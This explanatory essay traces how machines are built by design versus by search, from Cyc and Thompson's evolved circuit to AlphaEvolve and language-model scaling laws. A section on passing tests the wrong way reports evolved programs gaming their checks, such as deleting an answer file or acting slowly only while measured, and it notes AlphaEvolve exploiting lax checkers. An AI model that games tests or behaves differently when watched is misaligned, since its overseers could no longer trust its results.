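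The machine as a whole had a property that no module's specification mentioned, much as Walter's diagram of the tortoise left out the mirror. But people discovered it by deduction, from their understanding of how processors guess and how caches work. Decades of ordinary use on an enormous number of machines had not revealed the problem. An engineer who built processors by search, selecting whichever ran fastest, would have had good reason to keep the guessing.

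Spectre broke a carefully specified boundary between modules. Gabriel (2008), in *Design Beyond Human Abilities*, considers systems too large for anyone to specify this way. He imagines a health system that would connect every record, hospital and monitoring device. It would have a trillion lines of code, about as many as humanity had written by 2008. Teams with incompatible aims would build it over decades, and parts of it would always be failing.

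Some engineers had told Gabriel that such a system could be assembled from modules, just as a city consists of buildings. He replied that a city also needs streets, sewers, power, laws and an economy, which belong to no single building. He expected that people would have to study these systems with the methods of natural science. This remains a forecast about systems that didn't exist, but it suggests what the adder and seL4 had in common, which is that one small group could write down everything each machine was supposed to do.

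### Writing down what people know

Artificial intelligence researchers spent decades trying to write down what people know. In the 1970s and 1980s, many of them built expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules obtained from specialists. MYCIN, developed at Stanford, used several hundred rules to recommend antibiotics. In a blind test on meningitis cases, outside specialists rated its advice at least as highly as that of Stanford's physicians. Digital Equipment Corporation used another expert system, XCON, to work out which components a customer's computer order required.

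Expert systems did well in narrow fields with fairly stable rules, but their builders had to get every rule from an expert and revise the rules whenever the field changed. The programs also had no general knowledge to use outside their field. MYCIN, for example, had rules about infections but none about what a patient is.

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to supply that missing background by recording the common sense that people rely on without stating it. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how his team would take a sentence such as "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet" and ask how a reader knows whose head is meant. Readers know that horses have heads and barns don't. The team would then generalise this as far as they safely could, perhaps to "animals have heads", and write it in formal logic.

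After four decades and about 2,000 person-years of work, Cyc contained tens of millions of hand-written statements. Good generalisations saved the team a lot of work. They would have needed on the order of a hundred million rules to record separately that a moose is not a mouse, and the same for every other pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living things. Instead, they connected Cyc to the biological classification and added one rule, that two groups share no members unless one contains the other.

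Cyc succeeds at showing every step of its reasoning and the source of each premise. It can infer, for example, that a person watching their daughter take her first step is probably smiling. But most of its statements are only usually true. If an argument has a hundred independent premises and each holds 99 per cent of the time, they will all hold only 37 per cent of the time. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that long chains of such reasoning can go wrong.

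Speed was a further obstacle for Cyc. Its logic could express almost anything people say, but a general program for deducing consequences in it was far too slow. The team switched that program off after it ran out of time on more than a million queries in a row. Cyc now relies on over 1,100 special-purpose reasoners. The team often wrote a new one after asking human experts how they avoided a slow chain of deductions. As Turing had told his critics, knowing facts still leaves the problem of working out what follows from them.

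These figures come from Cyc's own founder. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) says that outsiders found the system difficult to judge because its owner kept it closed, which may also explain its lukewarm reception. Cyc's lack of influence therefore doesn't clearly show whether common sense can be written down. But the effort it took is informative. Lenat and Marcus report that larger teams generally got less done in total because their work lost coherence, so the company couldn't finish the task just by hiring more people.

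### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), a pioneer of machines that learn from reward, argued from such projects in *The Bitter Lesson* that building human knowledge into a program helps at first and then holds it back, while general methods keep improving as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing halves every two years, a fixed budget buys about a thousand times as much after twenty years, and few insights into chess or grammar improve a program that much.

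Rich Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" gives four main examples of search and learning beating methods built on human knowledge. In 1997 a computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by looking very far ahead, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Some twenty years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining looking ahead with what they had learned from playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, trained networks replaced programs that looked for edges and other features chosen by people.

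The chess example supports the cyberneticians less than it seems to. The machine that beat Kasparov searched through moves, but engineers designed the machine itself, including special hardware, and learning played little part. Go, speech and vision are better examples of building by search, because an automatic procedure set much of what was inside those programs.

Sutton's explanation for the pattern resembles what von Neumann said about visual analogy. Sutton argues that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should stop looking for simple descriptions of them and build only methods that can discover such complexity.

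Within days, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that the human knowledge had only moved into the design of networks and the preparation of data. Networks that label images, for instance, use convolution, which applies the same small set of weights at every position. Designers choose it because a cat is still a cat when it moves to the other side of the picture. Connecting every point of a 200 × 200 image to every point of a second layer of the same size takes 40,000², or 1.6 billion, weights, while a convolution over blocks of 3 × 3 points needs nine.

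Brooks also mentioned a network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a speed-limit sign. People allow for changes in lighting and see that the sign is red, but nobody had built this ability into the network. He thought that collecting and labelling enough images to teach it this ability would put in human knowledge, just as programming it directly would. He wanted comparisons to count everything each method uses, including human ingenuity and electricity.

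Sutton's essay allows for convolution, so he and Brooks disagree less about the facts than about how to describe them. Wolpert and Macready's theorems support Brooks to the extent that every search needs some knowledge of the problem. But knowing that objects can move around in a picture is very different from knowing how to recognise a cat. Earlier vision researchers had spent years trying to write down the second kind of knowledge, and the search succeeded without anyone supplying it.

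Sutton chose his examples to make a point, and four successes can't establish a law. Wikipedia's *Bitter lesson* cites a study of twenty years of papers from a leading computer-vision conference that found strong adherence to his principles. The study shows what researchers in one field came to prefer, and Sutton had already counted that field as a success. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts the pattern but asks which problems it covers and what to do about the rest. All of Sutton's cases have a result that is easy to check, such as a won game or a correctly transcribed sentence, and plenty of examples or games to learn from.

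Sutton has criticized language models, even though they seem to support his case, since general training procedures and huge amounts of computing produced them. Uzwyshyn reports that in a lecture at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Sutton said that training on nearly everything people have written had "lost its way". He proposed instead an agent that would learn from its own experience. It would set itself small tasks, learn how to do them and what usually follows from each, and use this to plan. Sutton and Brooks thus both object to describing trained systems as free of human knowledge. Brooks concludes that people should think more carefully about which knowledge they put in, while Sutton concludes that machines should depend on it less.

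Lenat and Marcus raised a different objection in 2023, that language models produce plausible text without reliable reasoning behind it. They recommended combining language models with a system like Cyc, so that each could check the other. Their examples, such as a chatbot that couldn't say whether Romeo dies in the play, come from models that are several generations old, but the proposal doesn't depend on those examples. A written chain of premises lets a person inspect an argument whether or not the model usually gets the answer right.

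### Specifications and modules

Much of this record depends on whether a person can specify the task. The abstract specification of seL4 took about four person-months to write. Nobody has written a comparable specification for recognising a stop sign in any light, from any angle, with or without tape on it. Without one, a designer can't divide the task among the parts or prove that the parts together perform it. But examples of stop signs are easy to collect, and a search can test candidates against them.

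The rules of Go fit on a page and determine exactly who has won, yet hand-designed programs played it badly for decades. A stone in one corner can decide whether a group in the opposite corner survives, so a designer can't work out the value of each region separately and add up the results. Knowledge-based design therefore needs more than a specification. People must also be able to split the task into modules whose effects on one another are few and known. Where this is only partly possible, as inside the seL4 kernel, design can still succeed, but it takes much more work.

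The same computer often handles both tasks suited to design from knowledge and tasks suited to search. Engineers can specify a neural network's arithmetic exactly and assign it to thousands of identical circuits. They design the training chips from knowledge, down to the adders, without having to know what any of the network's weights will mean.

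## What happened when engineers let machines evolve?

A search normally runs on a computer whose layers of abstraction shield it from the physics of the transistors. A few engineers instead let a search work directly on physical material, and judged each arrangement only by what it did.

### Pask's iron threads

Gordon Pask, a British cybernetician, tried letting a machine evolve in 1958, using a dish of chemicals. *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines* covers the dish and two of his other inventions, a light show driven by sound and a machine that trained people to use a keyboard.

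Pask placed small platinum electrodes in a solution of ferrous sulphate and connected them to a limited supply of current, as Bird and Layzell recount in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002). Threads of metallic iron tend to form out of the solution where the most current flows. Iron conducts better than the solution, so a thread draws more current and keeps growing, while a thread without current dissolves. Because the supply is limited, the threads compete for it, branching, merging and disappearing until a fairly stable network remains.

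A trainer watched an output driven by some of the electrodes and raised the current when the output came closer to what the trainer wanted, which let the network grow. Nobody specified where a thread should go. Vibration, temperature, magnetic fields and the chemistry of the solution all affect how threads form, so any of them could influence which networks received more current. Pask trained one network to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone in about half a day. He grew another that detected magnetism and a third that responded to acidity.

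The dish contained no microphone at the start. Bird and Layzell consider the device the first to build its own sensor by tinkering, much as evolution made ear bones out of jaw bones. They give no error rate for the ear and don't explain how the threads responded differently to the tones. The experiment shows that an unplanned structure can become sensitive to sound, but not whether the method would work on harder tasks.

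*The Natural History of Networks* (Pask, 1960) argued that anyone who wants to use a network's ability to organise itself must study it as a natural historian would, without expecting an ordinary explanation. Pask's examples included a marsh and a colony of micro-organisms. A year later, *The Cybernetics of Evolutionary Processes and of Self Organising Systems* (Pask, 1961) discussed surroundings that would adapt to the people in them. Pask thought that building such an environment was usually out of the question, and that "the best we can do is encourage the system to evolve". He also admitted that his own project on machines that learn about their environment had so far produced few tangible results.

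### Beer's search for a living controller

Stafford Beer hoped to use living things in a similar way. In *The Cybernetic Brain*, Pickering writes that Beer compared the automatic factory to a dog whose spinal cord had been severed from its brain. The factory would have reflexes, but a sudden change in the market could put it out of business. Beer wanted to give it an artificial brain that could run the company with survival as its criterion, leaving managers to decide which companies to encourage.

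Beer looked for organisms that could control a factory. He wanted to couple a colony to the factory so that each would disturb the other until both settled, as the units of Ashby's homeostat did. He tried *Euglena*, a single-celled pond organism that responds to light, and water fleas that had eaten iron filings, which let magnets influence them. He also kept a tank of mixed pond life, but none of these ever controlled a factory.

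A colony adapts in ways that help its members survive, but these need not help a steelworks. Beer still needed a way to make the colony uncomfortable whenever the factory did badly, so that selection would favor good management.

Pickering (2008), in *Beyond design*, sees this work as a form of engineering that does not try to dominate nature through knowledge. That was what both men wanted, but they produced only a few dishes of trained iron threads and no living controller.

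### A chip that learned to tell two tones apart

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) documents a later experiment in much more detail. Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuit can be changed by rewriting its memory. The chip had 64 × 64 cells, each of which could compute a simple logical function of signals from its four neighbours or pass those signals on. Thompson used only a 10 × 10 corner, which took 1,800 bits to configure, so there were 2^1,800 possible configurations, or about 10^542.

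The circuit had one input and one output. It was supposed to hold the output at one voltage when the input was a tone of 1,000 cycles a second (1 kHz), and at another when the tone was 10 kHz. This would be easy with a clock, because the circuit could count the ticks in each cycle. But Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. A signal passes through a cell in less than five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the lower tone lasts a thousandth of a second, more than 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

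Thompson used a genetic algorithm, a search loosely modelled on natural selection. It began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. A computer loaded each string into the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the average output voltage during each burst. The score was essentially the size of the difference between the averages for the two tones. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The algorithm produced the other 49 from parent strings, favouring those with high scores. It often joined part of one parent's string to part of another's, and it made an average of 2.7 random changes to each new string.

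Thompson's earlier attempts failed because he checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold that separates a digital 1 from a 0, so small improvements did not raise a circuit's score. His later scoring formula gave points to circuits that connected their input straight to their output, because the measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two tones. The search got stuck on such circuits until he adjusted the formula to give them a score of zero.

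| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| 1 | Constant, whatever the input |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,100 | Almost steady for 1 kHz, still roughly a copy for 10 kHz |
| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz |
| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz, high for 10 kHz with brief glitches |
| 3,500 | Correct, apart from rare spikes |
| 4,100 | Correct, with no spikes visible |

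High and low swapped along the way because the score counted only the size of the difference between them. Thompson let the search run to generation 5,000. The 250,000 tests, at five seconds each, took two to three weeks, and he worked on something else in the meantime.

Thompson said some of the intermediate outputs "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". The chip's makers intended each cell to be fully on or fully off. But the cells are made of transistors, whose voltages vary continuously, and the test did not require a circuit to use the transistors as switches.

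To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held cells at constant values and kept each change that did no harm. He could not hold the remaining 32 cells constant without making the circuit worse. Some of these could not affect the output through any path of wires, yet holding one of them constant ruined the performance. Thompson suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic fields. Ashby's method of deducing the behaviour of a whole from its parts and their couplings would have failed here, because the circuit diagram left some couplings out.

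The circuit worked perfectly over the ten-degree range of temperatures during the search. The output for the higher tone began to flicker when Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, and the output for the lower tone began to flicker when he cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. The best circuit's score fell by about 7 per cent on a different part of the same chip, and it also did worse on another chip of the same type.

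These weaknesses came from how the circuits were tested. The temperature had varied during the search, so circuits that could not cope with that variation scored badly. But every test had used the same small patch of silicon, so a circuit lost nothing by depending on that patch's peculiarities. The problem was fairly easy to correct. Another circuit in the final population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score in the new location, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages.

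### What an analysis could recover

In 1999 Thompson and Paul Layzell, a colleague at Sussex, published an attempt to explain the circuit. They first treated every cell as an ordinary logic gate, which gave them a diagram with three parts. While the input is high, the gates in two of the parts settle within 20 billionths of a second and stay fixed. The third part holds the output steady. When the input falls, the circuit takes 200 billionths of a second to produce the right output.

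The circuit responded to how long the input had been high, which was 500 microseconds for the lower tone and 50 for the higher one. Strangely, nothing in the circuit seemed to be happening for almost all of that time.

They looked for hidden activity, but the chip's power consumption fell to its idle level during the pulse. They brought signals from the circuit's loops out to a pin and saw no changes. They built a small detector on the chip for pulses too short to measure from outside, and it found none. A computer simulation did not reproduce the behaviour, and neither did a copy of the circuit made from separate chips.

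Thompson and Layzell found a better clue in the history of the search. They went back to the first ancestor that responded to frequency, which oscillated at one rate after a long pulse and at another after a short pulse. Its immediate predecessor didn't distinguish between the pulses, although the two circuits had identical logic diagrams. The difference had to come from something physical that a logic diagram doesn't show. Their best guess was that electric charge slowly built up or leaked away somewhere the chip's makers had not intended. Three years later, Bird and Layzell still described this as only a possibility.

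Thompson and Layzell explained much of the rest. They could simulate how two parts of the circuit turned a slight difference in the oscillations of the third into a clean output. The unconnected cells lay beside the paths of signals whose timing was critical, and disturbing the cells changed those signals' delays.

Some electronic circuits work normally for a long time and then suddenly change their behaviour, and a five-second test would be very unlikely to reveal this. But each time this circuit's input goes high, it resets the logic to the same fixed state, so Thompson and Layzell concluded that problems which build up over a long time were very unlikely. An engineer can therefore learn something about how a machine will behave over months without knowing how its central mechanism works.

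### The circuit that became a radio

Layzell also built a board on which a computer could connect transistors and other components in almost any pattern by opening and closing electronic switches. Bird and Layzell describe an experiment in which a genetic algorithm searched for a way to connect the board's components into an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The target frequency was 25,000 cycles a second. Engineers normally set an oscillator's frequency with a capacitor, but the only components available in this search were ten transistors.

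Transistors connected at random rarely oscillate, so a test that rewarded only oscillation gave the search nothing to build on. Layzell therefore gave some credit for any strong output, even noise, and more for a steady frequency close to the target. Half of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1 per cent of the target frequency.

Some other circuits scored well but did not oscillate steadily. They were amplifying radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. Tracks on the printed circuit board served as an aerial, and an open switch gave the circuit the very high resistance it needed to pick up such weak signals. The test measured the output for only about two thousandths of a second, and over that time the radio waves were steady enough to pass for an oscillation.

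The circuits that passed the test without doing the intended job were easier to explain than those that did it. When the experimenters replaced the transistors in a working oscillator with others of the same type, its frequency changed by up to 30 per cent. A simulation that included the unintended capacitances they expected to find did not oscillate at all. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that worked only while connected to the oscilloscope he was using to observe them.

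Bird and Layzell argue that a search inside a simulation could not have produced the radio. A programmer has to decide in advance what can affect a simulated circuit, and few would think to include the computer on the next desk. This is a convincing argument for using physical experiments to discover new kinds of sensor. It is also a reason to search in a simulation when an engineer wants a circuit that keeps working after someone unplugs a nearby soldering iron.

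### An antenna for a satellite

NASA used simulation to find an antenna for Space Technology 5, a mission of three small satellites. Linden, Hornby and colleagues report that the antenna had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit in a cylinder about 15 cm high and wide. It had to reflect less than 1 per cent of the power at its transmitting frequency and less than 4 per cent at its receiving frequency. It also had to send and receive well at all angles between 40 and 80 degrees from its axis.

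The engineers decided that the antenna would have four identical arms of bent wire. Each candidate was a short list of instructions for drawing one arm, such as adding a wire of a certain length or turning by a certain angle. A program copied the arm three times, and a simulator calculated how the whole antenna would perform. The score was the product of penalties for reflected power, for weak signals and for the number of directions in which the signal fell below the minimum, so lower scores were better. According to SpaceNews, the computers took about ten hours to produce the first design.

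*Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* records that the engineers had already built antennas and begun testing them for flight when the mission switched to a much lower orbit. The antenna now also had to work close to its axis, where the signals from four identical arms cancel. The engineers changed the design to a single arm, adjusted the score and had a new antenna in less than a month. It was launched into space on 22 March 2006.

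A contractor had also designed an antenna for the mission by conventional methods, with four wires wound in a spiral. Each satellite carried two antennas, so Linden and colleagues compared pairs on a model of the spacecraft. Two of the contractor's antennas were 38 per cent efficient, one of each type 80 per cent, and two evolved ones 93 per cent. The plots published with these figures are labelled with the name of a different evolved antenna, so the percentages may not apply exactly to the one that flew. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and make, compared with about five for the contractor's.

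The antenna looks like a bent paper clip, and it would be hard to say what each bend is for. But it is much less mysterious than Thompson's circuit, because the simulator can calculate its signal in any direction from its shape. Measurements in a test chamber confirmed that it met the requirements. The design also relied a good deal on human knowledge. Engineers chose the type of antenna, and when the orbit changed, they knew why four arms would no longer work.

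### Passing the test in the wrong way

A search run in simulation can't pick up stray radio waves, but it can still find solutions that meet the stated goal without doing what the researcher wanted. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects dozens of stories from researchers whose programs did this.

One researcher wanted simulated creatures that could jump. He scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and the search produced tall towers that did not jump. He then scored each creature by the height reached by the block that had started nearest the ground. The search produced a creature with a long pole for a body, which fell over and swung its foot into the air.

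Another group used evolution to repair faulty programs. A program meant to sort a list passed its test by returning an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. Another test compared a program's output with a file of correct answers. Evolution produced a program that deleted the file and output nothing, so there was no difference to detect.

Charles Ofria, who studies evolution in populations of self-copying programs, wanted to prevent mutations that made them copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it was faster than its parent. The programs in the main population eventually sped up anyway. When the survivors received the inputs used in the test environment, they did not copy themselves. Ofria then made the inputs in the two environments match, but programs evolved that used their fast method only some of the time, at random, so some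 were slow during the test and fast afterwards.

Lehman and colleagues chose these stories because they are surprising, so the collection doesn't show how often such things happen. It does show that results like the radio and the patch of silicon are not peculiar to electronics. In each case, the search selected for a high score, and there was an easier way to get one than the experimenter had in mind. A search can settle on an empty list unless the test excludes it, even though a human designer would usually rule that out without being told to.

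These failures were also easy to understand once someone looked at the winning solution, but they were difficult to anticipate, as an engineer must do to write a good test. Ofria's programs were harder to catch than the others because they behaved well whenever he measured them.

### Chips designed backwards

Engineers now use similar methods to design commercial types of hardware, such as radio chips. These chips contain small metal structures that guide and combine signals. Designers usually pick a familiar shape and adjust its dimensions, but Karahan, Liu and colleagues (2024) used inverse design, which starts from the desired signals and searches for a shape that produces them. They divided the available area into small squares, each either metal or empty. Even a 16 × 16 grid allows 2^256 patterns, or about 10^77.

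Simulating every candidate in full electromagnetic detail would take far too long, so the researchers trained a neural network to predict the simulation's result. This cut the time for a design from days or weeks to minutes. They then had chips made and measured them. These checks are necessary because a search that relies on approximate predictions may favour patterns for which the predictions are wrong.

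The resulting shapes look like random blotches, and Kaushik Sengupta, who led the work, has said that people cannot really understand them. As with the NASA antenna, this is true in the sense that no one can give a short reason for each piece of metal, but the laws of electromagnetism are known, and a simulation can calculate what a particular pattern will do.

### When the product is a readable program

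Friedberg's 1958 machine did worse than chance at writing programs, largely because almost any random change to a program breaks it. A language model can propose much better changes because it has learned from a huge amount of human-written code. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system of the same name that combines such a model with an evolutionary search. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an automatic test that scores the results. The system shows the language model some of the best programs so far and asks for improvements. It then runs the new versions and keeps promising ones for later rounds.

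Google used AlphaEvolve to improve the rule that assigns jobs to computers in its data centres. Google says the new rule recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of its computing resources worldwide. The company had also considered training a neural network, but it preferred the evolved rule partly because engineers could read the code, correct it and predict what it would do. Here the search produced a component no harder to understand than one written by a person.

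AlphaEvolve also worked on multiplying square matrices, which are tables of numbers. The ordinary method of multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. If we treat a 4 × 4 matrix as a 2 × 2 matrix of smaller matrices and apply his method twice, we need 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve improved a program that searches for such methods, and the improved program found one that needs only 48 for 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers.

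We can accept this result without trusting the search. Each matrix has 16 entries, and so does their product, so a checker can expand the algebra and compare 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 coefficients with the correct ones. If they all agree, the method works for every pair of matrices, just as eight checks were enough for the 64-digit adder. Thompson could test his circuit only on samples of its behaviour, but this check is a proof, so it rules out wrong answers on untested inputs.

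Passing a test usually doesn't prove that a solution is correct, and searches that use a language model also exploit weak tests. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*. They found that it was very good at finding flaws in the code that checked its answers, such as too much tolerance for approximate solutions. They had to tighten the checks, using exact arithmetic where they could.

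AlphaEvolve leaves its language model unchanged during a search. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) kept training their model while it worked on a single problem, so that its proposals would improve with experience. They reported better results than earlier systems on several tasks in mathematics and programming. People can still read the resulting programs and constructions, but these come from a network with billions of weights, which no one can read in the same way.

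## Do today's trained neural networks bear the argument out?

Large language models are among the most complex machines people have built by search. If complex machines escape prediction, these ones should.

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write a reply, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

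### What developers choose

Jamie Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) stress in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that nothing about how a network learns is hidden. Developers choose the architecture, the training text, the objective and the learning rule. Most language models use a version of the transformer, an architecture that lets the model draw on any earlier token when it predicts the next. The objective is usually to give a high probability to the token that actually comes next, and the learning rule is usually some form of gradient descent from random starting weights.

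Engineers choose a network's number of layers and its width, and training sets the weights. The width is how many numbers the network uses to represent each token. According to a formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), a standard transformer has about 12 × layers × width² weights, so one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 has about 1.5 billion. Even the engineers' choices can matter surprisingly little. A network with only six layers, but a width of 4,288, came within 3 per cent of the 48-layer network's error.

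In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei (2025) describes trained neural networks as "grown more than they are built", a phrase he credits to Chris Olah, his co-founder at the AI company Anthropic. A gardener chooses the species, the light and the trellis, which roughly determine where a plant will grow but not its exact shape. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose second chapter is called "Grown, Not Crafted". The book's *Resources for Chapter 2* contrasts AI systems with traditional handcrafted software.

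Stafford Beer hoped to use ready-grown controllers, but Amodei, Yudkowsky and Soares treat growth as a danger. Amodei wants researchers to learn how networks work internally before the networks become much more powerful. Yudkowsky and Soares, as Lawfare quotes them, think everyone will die if anyone builds a superhuman AI with anything like current techniques.

Amodei also calls this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology, which is debatable. As Simon and colleagues point out, people built steam engines before they had thermodynamics, and trial and error helped produce the first aircraft. But the builder of a steam engine knew what each valve was for, while nobody knows what most of the weights in a language model do.

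### Directed search on human text

Comparisons with plants and evolution leave out how much guidance the search gets. Thompson's genetic algorithm flipped bits at random and received only one score per circuit, while gradient descent calculates which way to adjust each weight.

The training text supplies even more guidance. The results of a thousand games yield at most about 1,600 bits. Kaplan and colleagues used about 23 billion tokens of training text with a vocabulary of 50,257, so each token can carry up to 15.6 bits and the whole text up to about 360 billion. The real figure is much lower because text is partly predictable, but it is still vastly more than 1,600 bits.

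People wrote that text, so it contains a lot of what they know, including much of the common sense that Lenat's team tried to write down by hand. This makes a language model easier to predict in one respect. Someone who knows that the training text includes plenty of French can expect the model to write French without looking at its weights, whereas Thompson had no such clue to how his circuit would work.

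### Forecasting the loss

During training, a program measures the model's error as a number called the loss. For one token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If p is 1/2, the loss is 0.69, and if p is 1/10, it is 2.30. The model's overall loss is the average over a large body of text.

Kaplan and colleagues trained networks of very different sizes and found that, with enough data, the loss L depends on the number of weights N as

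L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076.

This is a power law, so each doubling of N multiplies the loss by the same factor, 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. If we plot the logarithm of the loss against the logarithm of N, we get a straight line, which is easy to extend. The formula gives a loss of 2.30 for 1.5 billion weights, the same as if the model gave the right token a probability of one in ten every time. For 15 billion weights it gives a loss of 1.93, which corresponds to a probability of about one in seven.

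The loss also falls as a power of the amount of computing, with an exponent of about 0.05. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys later studies and finds that nearly all that fit a pure power law get about the same exponent. At that rate, halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much computing.

The line can't stay straight forever, because no model can predict text perfectly. A more careful formula adds a floor, c, giving L = aC^−b + c, where C is the amount of computing. OpenAI used this formula to forecast the loss of GPT-4, released in March 2023. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted a, b and c to small models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing. It made the forecast shortly after the main run began, without using any of that run's results. The forecast accurately predicted GPT-4's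 final loss on a large body of unseen computer code.

This is shortcut prediction, and it takes very little computing. OpenAI says that developing training methods that behave the same way at every scale was a central part of the project, so its engineers built in the shortcut on purpose, much as processor designers do. Outsiders can't repeat the forecast because the company didn't publish the model's size, data or training compute.

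*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, since the slope can change from one range or type of training to another. The law also forecasts only the average loss, which doesn't indicate which facts or skills the model will have gained at a given loss.

### Towards a theory of training

OpenAI's engineers had measured their curve but had no theory that predicted its slope. In 2026, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues proposed one in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, for the case where the amount of text is the limiting factor.

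Their argument starts from how far back a network can usefully look. Nearby words tend to be related, and the correlation between tokens n places apart weakens roughly as n^−β. But in a sample of P tokens, unrelated tokens also seem slightly correlated by chance, and this noise is about 1/√P. A network can learn to use a token n places back only if the real correlation stands out from the noise, so its reach grows as P^(1/(2β)). Knowing more of the preceding text reduces the uncertainty about the next token, which approaches its floor as n^−γ. If the network quickly learns to use everything within its reach, the part of the loss above the floor should fall as

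P^(−γ/(2β)).

For a collection of simple children's stories, Cagnetta and colleagues measured β as 0.88 and γ as 0.325, which gives an exponent of 0.325/1.76, or about 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles they predicted 0.141, with more uncertainty. When they trained networks on each collection, the losses fell at rates consistent with these predictions. By the same theory, doubling a network's reach in the stories takes about 3.4 times as much text (2^1.76).

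The theory relies on measurements of trained networks as well as of text. Few long passages occur twice, so counting can't establish how uncertain the next token is after a long passage. Cagnetta and colleagues therefore estimated γ from trained networks. They got consistent values from networks of different designs, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. Their largest experiments covered a reach of a few tens of tokens, and they leave open whether the theory holds for commercial models, which train on trillions of tokens.

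Other results suggest that the statistics of language can't be the whole explanation. As Cagnetta and colleagues acknowledge, *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found power laws even in networks trained on artificial data with no explicit power laws.

The steps of training also follow a regular pattern, which can be seen in the one-weight network that learned to turn 2 into 6. The slope of its error changes by 8 for each unit change in the weight, so each training step multiplies the weight's distance from the right value by 1 − 8η, where η sets the step size. With η at 0.1, the distance shrinks to a fifth at every step. If η is larger than 2/8, or 0.25, the weight overshoots by more each time.

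A large network has a similar limit. Its sharpness is the fastest change of slope in any direction, and training becomes unstable when the sharpness exceeds 2/η, where η is the step size. Simon and colleagues describe experiments on several kinds of network in which each step used all the training data. The sharpness rose during training to about 2/η and then stayed near that value. So one can predict a property of a network with a huge number of weights from the step size alone, without knowing what the network is learning.

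Simon and colleagues see such results as the start of a predictive science, which they call learning mechanics. It would mainly describe averages, as the physics of gases does. Engineers already use part of it when they tune the step size on a narrow network and transfer it to a much wider one. But Simon and colleagues consider a theory that follows individual weights in practical systems "all but hopeless", and expect a first-principles account of a whole language model to take considerable time.

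They also explain why mathematics alone may never describe what a network has learned. They invite sceptics to write a function that tells dogs from cats using only the brightness of each point in a picture, and say that people invented deep learning because such functions are so hard to express. Von Neumann made much the same point about visual analogy in 1948.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

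People who use a language model care less about its average loss than about whether it can do a particular task. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Typically, models up to a certain size do no better than chance, and larger ones do much better. They concluded that nobody can predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from the performance of smaller models. This doesn't imply that the behaviour can't be derived from the weights. *Emergence* (2025) traces the idea of emergence to the physicist Philip Anderson's article "More Is Different".

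Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the models. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model gets each one right independently with probability p, and a single mistake spoils the answer. The model then completes the task with probability p^10.

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of completing all ten |
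|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

As p rises from 0.70 to 0.95, the score on the whole task rises from 3 to 60 per cent. A researcher who scores only complete answers therefore sees a sudden jump in ability, even though accuracy on each step has improved steadily. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same summary of the finding, that sharp jumps in accuracy can hide a smooth improvement in the probabilities of individual tokens.

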